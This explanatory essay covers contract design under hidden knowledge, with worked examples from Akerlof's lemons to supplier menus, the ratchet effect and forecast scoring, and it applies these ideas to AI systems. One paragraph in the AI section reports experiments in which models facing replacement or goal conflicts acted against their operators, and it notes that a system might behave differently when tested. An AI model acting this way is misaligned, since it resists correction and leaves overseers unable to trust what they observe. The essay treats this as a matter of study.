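# Contract Design Under Hidden Knowledge: Menus, Hedging and Delegation to Capable AI Systems

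## Hidden knowledge and why more data may not remove it

Contract design under hidden knowledge is a branch of economics that studies deals in which one party wants something done and the party who can do it knows relevant facts that it may prefer not to reveal. Economists have worked on the problem since about 1970, usually by studying used cars, insurance, taxes and regulated monopolies. More recently, computer scientists have studied it in artificial intelligence (AI), where a customer often knows far less about a system than the company that sells it.

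When a homeowner hires a roofer to fix a leak, the homeowner is the *principal*, the party that delegates a task and designs the contract. The roofer is the *agent*, the party that does the task. After inspecting the roof, the roofer knows how long the repair will take, but the homeowner does not. Economists call a summary of that knowledge the agent's *type*, which here is a number of hours. A *contract* specifies what the roofer is paid and for what, and a *menu* is a set of contracts from which the roofer chooses one. Suppose the homeowner offers either $6,000 for the finished job or $50 an hour. A roofer who expects 80 hours of work would make $75 an hour on the fixed price and takes it. A roofer who expects 150 hours would make only $40 an hour on the fixed price and chooses the hourly rate instead. The homeowner can infer from the choice roughly how long the repair will take, even though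 the roofer never states it. The next section covers how to set the numbers in a menu and what the principal gives up to get the information.

*Hidden knowledge* is what the roofer privately knows before the deal, and *hidden action* is what the roofer does unseen afterwards, such as skimping on sealant under the tiles or stretching 80 hours of work into 150. Hidden action can easily stop the menu from working. If nobody can check the hours, the roofer with the easy job may do better by taking the hourly rate and dawdling.

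The economist Kenneth Arrow argued for the terms "hidden knowledge" and "hidden action" over the older "adverse selection" and "moral hazard", which come from insurance and fit only special cases. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) gives the physician, whose diligence a patient cannot check, as the standard case of hidden action. His example of hidden knowledge is a factory in a planned economy, whose managers understate what it can produce because a low target is easier to meet. With hidden knowledge, the principal may see everything the agent does and still not know whether it was the right thing to do.

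The usual remedy for hidden action is to pay for results. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example. The agent can idle at no cost, work at a cost of 1, or work harder at a cost of 2. Idling produces nothing. Either kind of work produces a result worth either 7 or 1 to the principal, and the chance of the better result is one half with ordinary work and five sixths with hard work. The principal sees the result but not the effort. A payment of 3 for the better result, and nothing otherwise, is just enough to make hard work worthwhile for the agent, and it leaves the principal 3.5 on average. The agent has nothing to reveal in this example, but when the agent knows something at the outset that the principal doesn't, the contract must also get the agent to reveal it.

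An agent can exploit hidden knowledge by *withholding*, which is saying less than it knows, or by *misreporting*, which is saying something false. A roofer who finds a rotten beam is withholding if he keeps quiet and misreporting if he tells the homeowner that the beams are sound. The difference matters in practice because only misreporting leaves a false statement that a customer or a court can later check against the facts.

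Staying silent can hurt the agent, though. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best ones will do so. Buyers then think less of the rest, which gives the next best a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unraveling. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and reports that unraveling often stops halfway, with sellers disclosing the flattering figures, delaying or burying the others, and adding complexity. Under voluntary nutrition labeling, the makers of better products disclosed but the makers of worse ones often did not, and the bad attributes became visible only when labels were mandatory.

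### Uncertainty from sampling and uncertainty from asymmetry

In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Michael Jordan (2025) makes hidden knowledge central to an argument about how to build AI. He describes two kinds of uncertainty. Sampling uncertainty, which statisticians usually study, arises because the available data are only part of what one would like to have, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Uncertainty from information asymmetry, which economists study, arises because the other party has private knowledge and may reveal or conceal it for advantage. In one passage Jordan writes only that the asymmetry does not *tend* to disappear with a larger sample. In another he says more strongly that it "does not go away by mere sampling" and calls for an economic mechanism, meaning a set of rules under which self-interested people end up doing what the designer hoped for. His leading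 example is a contract in the form of a menu. He also notes that people with a stake in an analysis may misreport by sending falsified data, or withhold by sending only the true data that suit them.

In an invented example, a firm wants an AI system to process its invoices. The provider runs the system on 400 test tasks, and it passes 80% of them. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from random sampling of the tasks, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. The firm asks for a bigger test. The system again passes 80%, this time of 40,000 tasks, and the standard error falls to 0.2 points. But the provider knows that the system fails on every handwritten invoice. These make up 10% of the firm's work, and neither test included any. The system will therefore succeed on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 0% = 72% of the firm's invoices.

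The algebra shows why the larger test barely helped. Let *s* be the share of the buyer's work that the test leaves out, *r* the success rate on everything else, and *f* the success rate on the missing part. The test estimates *r*, but the buyer will get (1 − *s*)*r* + *sf*. The gap between them is *s*(*r* − *f*), here 8 points, and it does not depend on the number of test tasks. With chance variation included, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls only from 8.2 points with 400 tasks to 8.0 with 40,000. The larger test also makes the buyer more confident in the wrong figure, since the true rate is four standard errors below the small test's result but forty below the large test's.

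This is partly an ordinary problem of a badly drawn sample. Jordan lists the when, where and who of data collection as a further source of uncertainty, and the 8 points would be missing even if the provider knew as little as the buyer. But when the provider knows more than the buyer, it could correct the error with one sentence, has a reason not to, and may have helped choose the test.

### What a sample can settle

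Suppose the buyer instead draws tasks at random from its own past invoices and checks the answers itself. A sample of only 50 tasks has about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of containing no handwritten invoice. With 400 tasks, the estimate centers on 72% with a standard error of 2.2 points, and the buyer sees about forty failures of the same conspicuous kind, so it doesn't need a menu to learn about the problem. Jordan's blunter sentence is therefore too strong as a statement about every kind of sampling, because a verifiable sample of the hidden quantity itself does shrink the gap.

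Jordan makes much of this qualification himself later in the same essay, where he describes prediction-powered inference. This statistical method compares a large model's predictions with the truth on a smaller set of cases where the user has real measurements, then corrects the estimate and its margin of error. Even AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and is accurate overall, needed this kind of correction. For certain questions about proteins with quantum fluctuations, where laboratory measurements are few, researchers found that relying on it led to confidence intervals so narrow that they missed the true value. Jordan adds that a provider who knows the customer holds local measurements has less to gain from slanted data and some reason to widen the model's coverage. The check therefore serves partly as a mechanism, because it changes what the provider has reason to report.

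Random samples of one's own work still have limits. If the hidden failure affected one task in a thousand, a sample of 400 would miss it two times in three, and the buyer would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The buyer's files also don't include next year's tasks, and the buyer cannot grade some answers at all. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) models a sale in which the buyer may, at a cost, test the delivered model on local data before paying, and it allows that bias in the data may distort the result.

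In the same model, the seller can announce one level of quality and then deliver another, which no earlier test could have caught. More generally, agents respond to being measured. Dütting and colleagues give the examples of credit scores and university exams, where people work on whatever features the scoring rewards. A provider who finds out which 400 invoices the buyer keeps for testing can train the system on those invoices. If the agent has adapted to the test, a larger sample of the same kind measures the adaptation more precisely. So Jordan's claim still applies broadly, to whatever the buyer does not sample and to whatever the agent can alter or select in response to the test.

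Experience is also a source of data, but people seem to learn rather little from it. Erlei and colleagues had 330 people make 30 decisions each, judging skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer alone or hand the case to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A third of the bad systems still had a high accuracy score, as might happen when a system does well on a benchmark but generalizes poorly. Participants who saw no scores overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three in ten and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their beliefs did not improve noticeably over the rounds.

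Showing the scores helped less as the share of bad systems rose. A buyer who knew that share could use Bayes' rule to work out the chance that a system with a high score was good: 87.5% when three in ten systems were bad, 67% when six were, and 25% when nine were. With the scores, participants earned about 36 extra coins per ten decisions when three in ten systems were bad and 24 when six were, but there was no reliable gain when nine were. A correct answer paid 30 coins. The design made learning somewhat difficult because the researchers replaced the pool after every decision, so participants could learn from experience about the average system but not about a particular one.

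### From used cars to menus

The modern theory began with buyers who know the average quality of the goods on offer but not the quality of any particular one. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) used the example of second-hand cars, "lemon" being American slang for a defective one. In its model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so selling any car could benefit both sides. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so there is a single price for all of them.

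At a price of 1, owners of cars worth more than 1 to them keep their cars. The cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, owners of cars worth more than 0.75 also keep theirs, average quality drops to 0.375, and a car is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2 and the value to a buyer is three quarters of *p*, which is less than *p*, so no cars sell. If both sides could see quality and buyers had the money, all the cars would sell, with an average gain of half a unit per car.

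Akerlof's used-car model is the clearest support for Jordan's distinction. Its buyers already know the whole distribution of quality, so a survey of a million used cars would teach them nothing, and the market still collapses. The claim applies only to data about used cars in general, because a mechanic's inspection of the particular car for sale would restore the trade.

Akerlof also applied the idea to medical insurance for people over 65, where higher premiums drive away healthier applicants, and to the costs of dishonesty, which include the honest business that never takes place as well as the losses of cheated buyers. He listed guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licenses as institutions that counteract the problem. These institutions complicate any test of the theory, because a market that has found a remedy no longer shows the problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences'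 *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the economics prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, calls some empirical results ambiguous and cites a study of second-hand small trucks that did not support the asymmetric-information hypothesis.

In 1973 Spence showed how the informed side can reveal what it knows through signaling. A capable worker acquires an education that a less capable one would not find worthwhile, even if it teaches nothing useful. Most of the contracts in the following sections derive from screening, which Michael Rothschild and Stiglitz introduced in 1976 as a method for the uninformed side. In their model, insurers cannot tell risky customers from safe ones, so they offer full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one. Risky customers buy full cover, while safe ones accept a deductible just large enough to put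 the risky ones off. William Vickrey in 1945 and James Mirrlees in 1971 had studied the related problem of a tax authority that cannot observe how productive people are. In Arrow's version, a utility company knows what proportion of its customers are heavy users but not which ones, so it lets them sort themselves by choosing among rate schedules.

All of this assumes that the principal can imagine every possible type of agent. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) drops that assumption and finds that the menu may then contain no suitable option for some types. Agents of an overlooked type sometimes gain by telling the principal that the type might exist, but if the principal has overlooked only types with lower costs, no agent has a reason to mention them. The buyer of the invoice system is in a similar position, because a firm that has never thought about handwriting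 will not ask for a price that depends on it.

### What an AI system may know that its user does not

With AI, both the provider and the system itself could be treated as the agent. The provider is a firm selling a product, so the theory above applies to it more or less unchanged. The system may also hold information that its user lacks. Saying that it "knows" something here need only mean that the information is present in the system and could affect what it does.

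The most obvious kind of hidden knowledge is facts about the task. A system that has read 300 files and returns a one-page summary has seen at least 299 pages of material that the user has not. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) identifies the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, as a source of private information whenever one agent delegates to another. The paper also lists the model's internal computation, which outsiders can record but can barely interpret, and its reasoning traces, the intermediate text it generates before answering, which the principal may see only partly or not at all.

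A system's aims are more contentious. Rauba and colleagues cite simulated settings in which models faced replacement, or a conflict between their goals and their operator's, and then acted against the operator's interests. Those experiments show that such conduct is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use. They also bear on sampling, because a test of aims is informative only if the system behaves under test as it does elsewhere, and a system with something to hide would have a motive to behave differently.

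Hidden knowledge can also concern abilities, including the ability to answer a question correctly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared what three small open models express with what they encode. They gave the models about 1,700 factual questions, drew 1,000 answers to each, and measured how often different methods ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states did better than the models' own output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40% (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

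Nothing in that experiment suggests that the models withheld answers on purpose, and they are small systems of an older generation. But in this case, a thousand samples of output failed to reveal something that could be found by examining the model's internals. For many commercial systems, the provider has the access needed to do that and the customer does not.

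## How a menu of contracts makes an agent reveal what it knows

The roofing example gave the numbers in the homeowner's two offers without showing how to choose them. Choosing them takes some algebra, because each type of agent compares the option meant for it with the options meant for other types. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, a standard textbook, do this algebra for a buyer (the principal) who orders goods from a supplier (the agent) without knowing what they cost to make.

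Suppose a supplier's cost per unit is either 1 or 2, with equal probability. The supplier knows its cost, but the buyer knows only the odds. The buyer values a quantity *q* at 10*q* − *q*²/2, so one more unit is worth about 10 − *q*, a little less than the unit before it.

A buyer who knew the supplier's cost would keep ordering until the value of the next unit equaled its cost. The buyer would order 9 units from a cheap supplier (10 − 9 = 1) and 8 from an expensive one (10 − 8 = 2). The buyer would pay only the supplier's cost and keep 49.5 − 9 = 40.5 in the cheap case and 48 − 16 = 32 in the expensive one, an average of 36.25.

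Now suppose the buyer doesn't know the supplier's cost and offers both deals, hoping each type of supplier will take the one meant for it. The cheap supplier breaks even on 9 units for 9. If it takes the expensive supplier's deal instead, it makes 8 units at a cost of 8 and is paid 16, for a profit of 8. Both types therefore choose 8 units for 16, and the buyer ends up with 32 whichever type it faces.

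### Finding the best menu

Let the menu be *q*₁ units for a payment *t*₁, meant for the cheap supplier, and *q*₂ units for *t*₂, meant for the dear one. A supplier will sign only if it does at least as well as by refusing, which is its *participation constraint*. The menu is *incentive compatible* if each type does best by choosing the option meant for it. That makes four conditions:

- The cheap supplier prefers its own option: *t*₁ − *q*₁ ≥ *t*₂ − *q*₂.
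- The dear supplier prefers its own option: *t*₂ − 2*q*₂ ≥ *t*₁ − 2*q*₁.
- The cheap supplier is willing to sign: *t*₁ − *q*₁ ≥ 0.
- The dear supplier is willing to sign: *t*₂ − 2*q*₂ ≥ 0.

Adding the two preference conditions gives *q*₁ ≥ *q*₂, so no menu can get the high-cost supplier to deliver more than the low-cost one, whatever the buyer wants.

Only two of the four conditions determine how much the buyer pays. The high-cost supplier has to break even, so the buyer pays it *t*₂ = 2*q*₂. The low-cost supplier could take that same option and make a profit of *q*₂, because it saves 1 on every unit, so the buyer must let it earn at least *q*₂ on its own option. The lowest payment that does this is *t*₁ = *q*₁ + *q*₂. The profit *q*₂ is the low-cost supplier's *information rent*, which the buyer pays to keep it from choosing the high-cost supplier's option.

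The rent doesn't depend on *q*₁, so the buyer orders the full 9 units from the cheap supplier. Another unit from the dear supplier adds about 8 − *q*₂ to the buyer's payoff but also adds 1 to the cheap supplier's rent. The two types are equally likely, so the buyer stops where 8 − *q*₂ = 1, at 7 units. The best menu is therefore 9 units for 16 or 7 units for 14, and the suppliers' profits are as follows.

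| Supplier | 9 units for 16 | 7 units for 14 | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap (unit cost 1) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Dear (unit cost 2) | −2 | 0 | 0 |

All four conditions hold. The cheap supplier is indifferent between the two options, but a cent more for the 9 units would make it prefer that option. The buyer keeps 49.5 − 16 = 33.5 when the supplier is cheap and 45.5 − 14 = 31.5 when it is expensive, or 32.5 on average.

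The best single contract is 8 units for 16, which both types accept and which leaves the buyer 32. A contract that only the cheap supplier accepts, 9 units for 9, yields 40.5 half the time, or 20.25 on average. So in this example the menu recovers only 0.5 of the 4.25 that the buyer loses by not knowing the cost. Of the remaining 3.75, 3.5 is rent, since the buyer pays the cheap supplier a rent of 7 half the time. The other 0.25 is lost because the dear supplier makes 7 units instead of 8.

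The buyer makes that cut even though the eighth unit is worth 2.5 to it and costs the high-cost supplier only 2 to make. Restoring the unit would force the buyer to pay the low-cost supplier 17, and the buyer's average payoff would fall to 32.25. The Nobel Prize's summary *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* gives an example from environmental regulation. Companies that claim high costs of reducing emissions must be held to a low level of activity, or every company would make the same claim.

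The best menu depends on how common cheap suppliers are. If four suppliers in five are cheap, the buyer pays rent more often, so it cuts the expensive supplier's order further, to 4 units for 8, while the cheap one delivers 9 for 13. The menu then earns the buyer 34 on average, against 32.4 for the best single contract. Once the share of cheap suppliers reaches eight ninths, the buyer does best to buy only from them, and pays no rent.

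Laffont and Martimort point out that the lost trade does not by itself justify government intervention, because a well-meaning official who didn't know the supplier's cost would face the same four conditions.

### When the buyer can avoid the rent

The calculation assumes that the buyer learns about the cost only through the supplier's choice. Suppose instead that an audit after delivery indicates the true cost three times in four, and that a court will accept its result. The buyer can then offer to pay 20 for 8 units if the audit indicates a high cost and 4 if it indicates a low one. A high-cost supplier that takes this deal receives 16 on average, which just covers its cost. A low-cost supplier would receive 8 on average, which also just covers its cost, so it gains nothing by posing as a high-cost one. The buyer can therefore order 9 units from a low-cost supplier or 8 from a high-cost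 one without paying any rent. But a high-cost supplier loses 12 when the audit is wrong, so the scheme works only with suppliers that can bear such a loss and don't mind the risk.

The buyer can also get this result by signing the contract before the supplier learns its cost. The buyer promises to pay the full value of whatever the supplier delivers, minus a fixed fee of 36.25. The supplier then earns the most by delivering 9 units if its cost turns out to be low and 8 if it turns out to be high. It makes 4.25 when its cost is low and loses 4.25 when its cost is high, so it breaks even on average. But Laffont and Martimort note that a supplier that discovers its cost is high will want to get out of the deal.

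### From two types to many

With a whole range of possible costs, each type is tempted to imitate the one just above it. Let θ be the unit cost, *F*(θ) the share of suppliers whose cost is θ or less, and *f*(θ) the density of suppliers at θ, meaning how thickly they cluster there. A supplier whose cost is slightly below θ can take θ's contract and save the difference on every unit, so the buyer must leave it that much more profit. One more unit from the suppliers at θ therefore raises the rent of all the cheaper ones. The buyer pays this extra rent to a share *F*(θ) and gets the extra unit only from the suppliers at θ, so the added rent per unit received is *F*(θ)/*f*(θ). The buyer should order as if the cost were

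θ + *F*(θ)/*f*(θ).

Economists call this sum the *virtual cost*. In the two-type example, the high-cost supplier's virtual cost is 2 plus 1 for the rent, and setting 10 − *q* equal to 3 gives the 7 units.

If costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, then *F*(θ) = θ − 1 and *f*(θ) = 1. The virtual cost is 2θ − 1, and the buyer orders 11 − 2θ units. The lowest-cost supplier delivers 9, as it would under full information. A supplier with a cost of 1.5 delivers 8 instead of 8.5, and the highest-cost supplier delivers 7 instead of 8. The buyer can arrange this with one payment schedule instead of an endless list of contracts. It pays 14 for the first 7 units and then a price per further unit that falls steadily from 2 to 1, so the supplier receives 15.75 for 8 units and 17 for 9. Each supplier stops where the price of one more unit equals its cost. The buyer's average payoff is 32.17, against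 36.17 with full information and 32 with the best single contract.

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) applies this reasoning to a regulator who sets a monopoly's price and subsidy according to the cost the firm reports. The firm must not lose money and must have no incentive to misreport. The regulator cares about the firm's profit as well as consumers, which reduces the distortion. In the two-type example, a regulator who values a dollar of profit at 50 cents would treat only half the rent as a cost and order 7.5 units from the high-cost firm. A regulator who values it at a full dollar would order 8. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) studies the same firm when subsidies are impossible and gives conditions under which a price cap is the best policy.

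Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen had solved the selling side of the problem in 1978, for a monopolist that offers goods of different quality to customers whose tastes it can't observe. Here the seller has to keep the keenest customers from buying the cheaper versions meant for others, so it makes those versions worse than it would under full information. The keenest customers get the same quality as they would under full information. When the seller varies quantity instead of quality, the result is a quantity discount. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes this as a good match with how sellers actually price.

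Sometimes no incentive-compatible menu can achieve the quantities the formula gives. Suppose unit costs are 1, 2 or 3, and the shares of suppliers are 50%, 10% and 40%. An extra unit from suppliers with a cost of 2 raises the rent of those with a cost of 1, who are five times as common, so the virtual cost is 2 + 50/10 = 7. For suppliers with a cost of 3, it is only 3 + 60/40 = 4.5. The formula therefore gives 3 units for suppliers with a cost of 2 and 5.5 for those with a cost of 3, but under an incentive-compatible menu, suppliers with higher costs can't deliver more. The buyer does best to *pool* these two types by offering them the same contract, here 5 units for 15. Suppliers with a cost of 1 deliver 9 units for 19. Pooling is necessary whenever virtual cost falls as true cost rises, which happens where one type of supplier is scarce compared with the types whose costs are closest to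 its own. It is never necessary when costs are evenly spread, or with many other familiar distributions.

### Why a menu is enough

The *revelation principle* implies that a buyer cannot do better than a menu by using a more elaborate procedure, such as interviews, questionnaires or several rounds of haggling. Whatever a procedure achieves, the buyer could also achieve by asking the supplier to report its type, under rules that make an honest report the supplier's best choice. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973. Roger Myerson later gave it its most general form, which also covers hidden actions and procedures with several stages.

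The proof starts with any procedure in which each type of supplier has worked out its best strategy. Suppose the supplier now reports its type to a clerk, who plays that type's strategy on its behalf. A low-cost supplier that claimed to have high costs would get what it could have got in the original procedure by acting like a high-cost supplier. It preferred its own strategy then, so it cannot gain by lying to the clerk now. The same holds for every other type, so each reports honestly and gets the same result as before.

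With a single agent, the procedure amounts to a menu. Each way the supplier might behave leads to some quantity and some payment, so the supplier is in effect choosing from a list of quantity-payment pairs. Two types of supplier can pick at most two of these pairs, so the buyer can remove the rest.

Suppose the buyer haggles, opening with 9 units for 12 and moving to 8 units for 16 if the supplier refuses. The cheap supplier foresees the better offer and refuses, so both types of supplier end up selling 8 units for 16. The buyer could instead threaten to walk away one time in eight after a refusal. That cuts the cheap supplier's expected profit from refusing to 7, so it now accepts an opening offer of 9 units for 16. But the buyer also walks away from one dear supplier in eight, and its average payoff is 30.75. The 9-or-7 menu pays the cheap supplier the same rent but yields 32.5, because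 ordering one unit less from every dear supplier costs the buyer less than sometimes ordering nothing. Laffont and Martimort prove that randomizing cannot help the buyer when extra units are worth less and less and the supplier's cost rises in proportion to quantity.

The principle assumes that the buyer will stick to the rules after hearing the report, and that any type can make any claim. The second assumption fails if a claim needs proof that only some types have (a later section covers agents who can hide their ability but can't fake it). The Academy adds that a procedure with an honest outcome may also have other, worse outcomes. This is a serious problem when several agents must guess what the others will do, but with one agent it arises only when the agent's best options are tied.

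### When effort is hidden too

The supplier in these examples can't slack off, because the buyer can count the units. Often, though, an agent has hidden knowledge and also chooses a hidden action. *Module 3*, a set of lecture notes by Georgiadis, works through a model by Laffont and Jean Tirole in which a buyer sees a project's final cost but not how hard the firm tried to keep it down.

Suppose a project would cost either $4 million or $4.5 million without any effort to save, with equal probability. Cutting the cost by *e* million dollars takes effort equivalent to a cost of *e*²/2 million dollars for the firm, so the ideal saving is $1 million. The buyer reimburses the recorded cost and adds a fee. Its best menu offers a fee of $625,000 for a recorded cost of $3 million, or $125,000 for a recorded cost of $4 million. The firm with the easy project takes the larger fee and saves the full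 $1 million. This leaves it a profit of $125,000 after effort, the same as it would get by taking the smaller fee and making no effort. The firm with the hard project takes the smaller fee, saves only $500,000 and breaks even.

The buyer pays $3.875 million on average, compared with $4 million under a fixed price high enough to make the hard project worth taking on, and an average of $3.75 million with full information. As with the roofer's menu, the firm with the easy job keeps whatever it saves and covers any overrun, as it would under a fixed price, while the firm with the hard job gets most of its cost back and has a weaker incentive to save.

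Here the buyer could see the final cost. Computer scientists have studied a harder case, in which the principal sees only an outcome that depends partly on chance, and a contract sets a payment for each outcome. The agent has one of *T* types and chooses among *n* actions. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020), in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, asked how much more the principal can earn from a menu than from the best single contract. They found a problem in which the principal earns about twice as much from a menu, and they showed that, when all types have the same costs and are equally likely, the ratio is at most a constant times *n* log *T*. They left open whether the ratio could grow without limit.

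*The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) gives examples in which the best menu earns the principal many times more than the best single contract. In some, there are only three types of agent, and the ratio between the two payoffs grows in proportion to the number of actions. In others, the agent can only work or idle, and the ratio grows with the logarithm of the number of types.

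In the three-type construction, the principal can get good work from one type only by paying well for an outcome that is worthless in itself. Another type, the idle one, produces the same outcome without doing anything useful. A single contract that pays for the outcome wastes money on the idle type, and one that doesn't pay for it gets little work. A menu solves this by adding a second contract that pays for something only the idle type can produce, so that type chooses it over the first. The third type is included for technical reasons.

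In the construction with many types, each type has its own outcome, which it produces by working and the other types can produce by idling. A menu can offer each type a bonus for its own outcome. If a single contract offered all the bonuses, most types would idle and collect the bonuses meant for other types.

These results concern extreme worst cases. In the three-type construction, the two types that create the gap turn up less than once in 10²⁵ draws. The gain in an ordinary contract could be as small as the 0.5 in the supplier example, and the proofs don't establish how often it is larger.

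Lotteries, which are useless in the supplier example, can help here. A *linear* contract pays the agent a fixed share of the value it produces. A plain menu of shares is pointless because everyone takes the largest, but a menu of lotteries over shares can be useful, as an example from Guruganesh and colleagues shows. In one version, a specialist can either produce a result worth 4 at a cost of 3.6 or do nothing. A generalist can produce something worth 0.5 for free or something worth 1 at a cost of 0.25. The agent is equally likely to be either type.

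No single share earns the principal more than 0.25 on average. If the agent's share is 90%, the principal keeps 0.4 from the specialist and 0.1 from the generalist. If it is 50%, the principal keeps 0.5 from the generalist, and the specialist stays idle. The principal can instead let the agent choose between a certain 50% share and a lottery with a one-in-three chance of a 90% share and otherwise nothing. The generalist takes the certain 50% because it is worth 0.25 to it and the lottery only about 0.22. The specialist breaks even at best, so it is willing to take the lottery. The principal's average rises to about 0.32.

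Lotteries also make the best menu easier to compute, because fast methods exist for finding the best menu of lotteries. But Guruganesh and colleagues proved in 2020 that no fast method for finding a single contract or an ordinary menu can get arbitrarily close to the best profit, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Later work reviewed in *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) shows that this difficulty remains even when the hidden knowledge is a single number, although a fast method can then come within a small fixed amount of the best profit.

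In practice, lotteries are awkward to enforce. As Laffont and Martimort observe, an agent who draws the bad prize cannot tell whether the principal cheated, and a court could detect cheating only from the record of many draws.

### Several hidden facts and the cost of writing terms

When suppliers differ in one hidden number, such as unit cost, they can be ranked from cheapest to most expensive, so the buyer knows which would be tempted to imitate which. When they also differ in a second, such as set-up cost, there may be no single ranking. Suppose one supplier has a unit cost of 1 and a set-up cost of 5, and another has a unit cost of 2 and no set-up cost. The first is more expensive for an order of 4 units (9 against 8) but cheaper for an order of 8 (13 against 16), so which of them would imitate the other depends on the menu.

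A buyer who overlooks the second number may also lose suppliers it would like to keep. If a cheap supplier has a hidden set-up cost of 8, 9 units cost it 17 and 7 units cost it 15. It would lose money on either option of the 9-or-7 menu, so it rejects both, although 9 units are worth 49.5 to the buyer. Auctions have a similar problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 2001 result by Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu that, when bidders' hidden knowledge has several dimensions, there is in general no incentive-compatible way to ensure that an object always goes to the person who values it most.

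Menus are also costly to write. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) separates the cost of drafting terms in advance from the cost of proving afterwards that someone broke them. Even a small drafting cost makes it best to offer a limited number of options, however many types of agent there are. A cost of proof alone doesn't, even if it is large, because the principal considers how the menu affects what agents do and therefore how often it will need proof.

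For the supplier with evenly spread costs, a short menu achieves most of the possible gain. The continuous price schedule beat the best single contract by about 0.17. A menu with two options, 8.5 units for 16.5 or 7.5 units for 15, beats that contract by 0.125, three quarters as much. Further options soon add less than they cost to draft. Corrao and colleagues also find that their upper limit on the number of options need not rise with the stakes. This may be why billion-dollar contracts still contain phrases such as "best efforts".

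### Commitment and the ratchet effect

Everything so far depends on *commitment*, the buyer's ability to keep to its terms after the supplier's choice has revealed the cost. Once a supplier has picked 9 units for 16, the buyer knows the goods cost 9 to make and will be tempted to pay only 9. A supplier who expects to be paid only 9 won't pick that option.

Changing the contract later can hurt the buyer even when both sides agree to the change. Once a supplier has picked 7 units for 14, the buyer knows that the supplier has high costs and that an eighth unit would be worth more than it costs. If the two then agree on 8 units for 16, the buyer gains 0.5 and the supplier loses nothing. But a low-cost supplier who expects this can now earn a profit of 8 by pretending to have high costs, so the buyer has to pay 17 for the 9 units, and the buyer's average payoff drops to 32.25. In a one-off sale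 this danger is often small. Laffont and Martimort note that if the supplier simply chooses a quantity and delivers it, there is nothing left to renegotiate, and that a supplier who has built a plant for 7 units can't easily produce an eighth.

Getting an agent to reveal what it knows is much harder when the parties deal repeatedly. The agent hides its ability now because it fears harsher terms later, which is called the *ratchet effect*. Arrow's factory managers, for example, have a reason to keep output low if a good year means a higher target the next year. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the early analysis to Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Tirole in 1985 and to Laffont and Tirole in 1988.

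Suppose the buyer orders once a year for two years and can't commit in advance to the second year's terms. In the first year, it offers the menu of 9 or 7 units. A cheap supplier makes a profit of 7 from either option. If it takes the 9-unit option, it reveals its low cost, and the next year the buyer offers a price of 9 for 9 units, which leaves the supplier no profit. If it takes the 7-unit option, the buyer concludes that it is expensive and the next year pays it 16 for 8 units, which gives it another 8 in profit. Over the two years, the cheap supplier therefore makes 15 by pretending to be expensive, compared with 7 by being honest.

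The buyer might make up the difference by raising the first-year payment for 9 units from 16 to 24. Then the high-cost supplier would take that option too, make a profit of 6, and turn down the next year's order. For the two types to choose different options, the first-year quantities must differ by at least 8 units. The best such menu offers 14 units for 28 or 6 units for 12, even though the buyer can use only 10 units and would throw the rest away. It yields the buyer 26 in the first year and, because the buyer then knows the supplier's cost, 36.25 in the second, for a total of 62.25.

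The buyer makes more if it learns nothing in the first year. If it orders 8 units for 16 from everyone that year and offers the 9-or-7 menu only in the second, it makes 32 + 32.5 = 64.5. A buyer who could commit to ignoring what the first choice revealed would offer the 9-or-7 menu in both years and make 65.

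## Paying experts for forecasts

Like the supplier in the last section, who privately knew a cost, an expert has private information, in this case a belief about the future that nobody else can check directly. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2025) point out that investors, politicians and racetrack bettors sometimes buy advice without hard evidence, so only the adviser's incentives support honesty. The principal can strengthen those incentives by making the payment depend on what eventually happens.

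Suppose an energy company asks an analyst how likely the government is to renew a solar subsidy. A simple scheme would pay her the probability she reports, *r*, if the government renews the subsidy and 1 − *r* if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she expects to earn 0.58 by reporting 0.7 but 0.70 by reporting 1, so the scheme encourages her to exaggerate.

The *quadratic rule*, a version of a formula Brier published in 1950, corrects this. It pays 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. The table shows three possible reports.

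| Report | Paid if renewed | Paid if not | Expected by an analyst who believes 0.5 | Who believes 0.7 | Who believes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
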